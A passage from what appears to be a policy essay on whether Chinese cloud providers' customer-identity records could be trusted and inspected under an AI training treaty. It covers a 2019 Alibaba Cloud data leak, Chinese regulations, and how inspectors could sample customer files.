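Records that identify every customer put all of them at risk if they leak. Alibaba Cloud leaked registration details in November 2019, and the leak became public in August 2021, when Coco Feng reported on it in the *South China Morning Post*. *Alibaba Cloud data leak ‘violated Cybersecurity Law’ in 2019 and must rectify* (Dissent, 2021), a post on DataBreaches.net, reproduces the opening of Feng's report.

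Feng quotes a letter of 5 July 2021 from the Zhejiang Communications Administration, the provincial telecom regulator. The regulator found that the company had "disclosed user registration information to a third-party partner without consent", in breach of the Cybersecurity Law, and told it to put this right. It sent the letter about 20 months after the leak, once it had handled a complaint. Neither Feng's opening nor TechNode's account gives the number of customers affected, so the scale of the harm is hard to judge.

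Since Alibaba Cloud blamed an outsourced worker, stronger defences against hackers might not have prevented the leak. MIIT's circular of 13 January 2025, which introduced the data-centre guidance, addresses this kind of weakness. China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025) summarises it as requiring data centres to set out each party's responsibilities in their contracts with customers and outside suppliers. Under the guidance, an operator must also explain the purpose and scope of the sharing to customers, and get their permission, before giving their data to anyone else. These provisions seem to have been written mainly for the data that customers store on the machines, and may not cover the sign-up file.

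A threshold would reduce the damage from such leaks. A provider that had to investigate only its fifty largest customers would hold only fifty sensitive files. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, however, each file would contain more information than a Chinese sign-up file does.

### What a foreign government could conclude

Article 21 of the Anti-Fraud Law requires cloud companies in mainland China to know their customers' names. The law's text does not show whether companies comply, and even if they do, an outsider such as a foreign official may have no way to confirm it.

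There is reasonable evidence that companies apply the rule. Their own guides describe a purchase process that stops unverified customers, and an outsider could test this by trying to buy a server without verifying. Regulators have punished some companies that didn't comply. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, reports that MIIT conducts inspections and imposes penalties in the telecom sector. Article 28 of the Anti-Fraud Law directs the financial, telecom and internet regulators to inspect how companies carry out that law.

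Most of this evidence comes from the companies or from the authorities that supervise them. The test purchase is independent, but it shows only that the system refuses a customer who gives no name, not how many existing files are accurate. Article 28 doesn't require inspectors to publish their findings. The tests of data-centre systems that Zhong Lun describes produce reports that go to MIIT, but a system can pass a technical test while holding false names.

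An audit would be much better evidence if the auditors published the providers' names, how they chose the files, and how many failed. It would be better still if the auditors didn't depend on the ministry for their work.

American export controls already rely to some extent on Chinese checks. The January 2026 rule on H200 chips requires the exporter to provide a certificate about the recipient's KYC procedures. The exporter can read those procedures and perhaps watch a demonstration, but unless it also sees customer files, its certificate is evidence that the recipient has suitable rules and only weak evidence that the recorded customer names are correct.

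How far to trust the records also depends on what the Chinese government wants. In a fraud case it has good reason to want true names, so a foreign police force looking for the same swindler could reasonably rely on the records it shares. Under a treaty limiting the training of powerful models, however, the developer breaking the limit might be a state laboratory or a company the government favoured, and the officials who can demand a provider's file could also keep it from an inspector. A Chinese inspector would have the same worry about records held by an American company with close ties to the US government.

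The legal routes for sharing are also narrow. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law could prevent a regulator from passing on information for a purpose other than cybersecurity. Article 52 of the draft cybercrime law provides for international police cooperation, under treaties or reciprocity, but only for cybercrime aimed at China from abroad and offences that Chinese citizens commit overseas. A request to identify who trained a model in Hangzhou would fit neither category, so the treaty itself would have to give a treaty body a right of access.

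### What a sample of customer files would show

If a treaty gave inspectors that right, they could draw accounts at random from a provider's billing records rather than from its list of verified customers, which would omit any account that had escaped the check. For each account, they would look for a name, a valid code or ID number, and a record of the check dated before the first purchase. They could then compare companies' details with the public register.

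If 300 randomly chosen files contained no faults, the inspectors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the files were faulty, since at a fault rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 good files in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This would be good evidence that the provider applies Article 21, but weak evidence about rare cases, which may matter most. If five of a provider's 1,000 largest customers were fronts, a random sample of 100 would miss all five about 59% of the time. Inspectors concerned with AI training would therefore do better to examine every customer above a certain size.

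Even then, checking the file would not be enough, because a front company like those in the police cases would pass. To find out who controlled the account, inspectors would have to compare sign-in logs with the company's staff, visit its office, and ask about its owners, much as a bank does for a risky customer.

Inspectors would also have to make sure the billing records were complete. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the listed accounts add up to 5 million, the other 2.2 million were either unused or sold to a customer the provider left off the list. Inspectors might use electricity records to tell which.

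The provider wouldn't have to send customers' names abroad. It could give the treaty body a list of numbered accounts with the chip-hours for each, and the body could choose which accounts to examine. Inspectors from both sides could then open the identity records for those accounts in China and report only how many passed.
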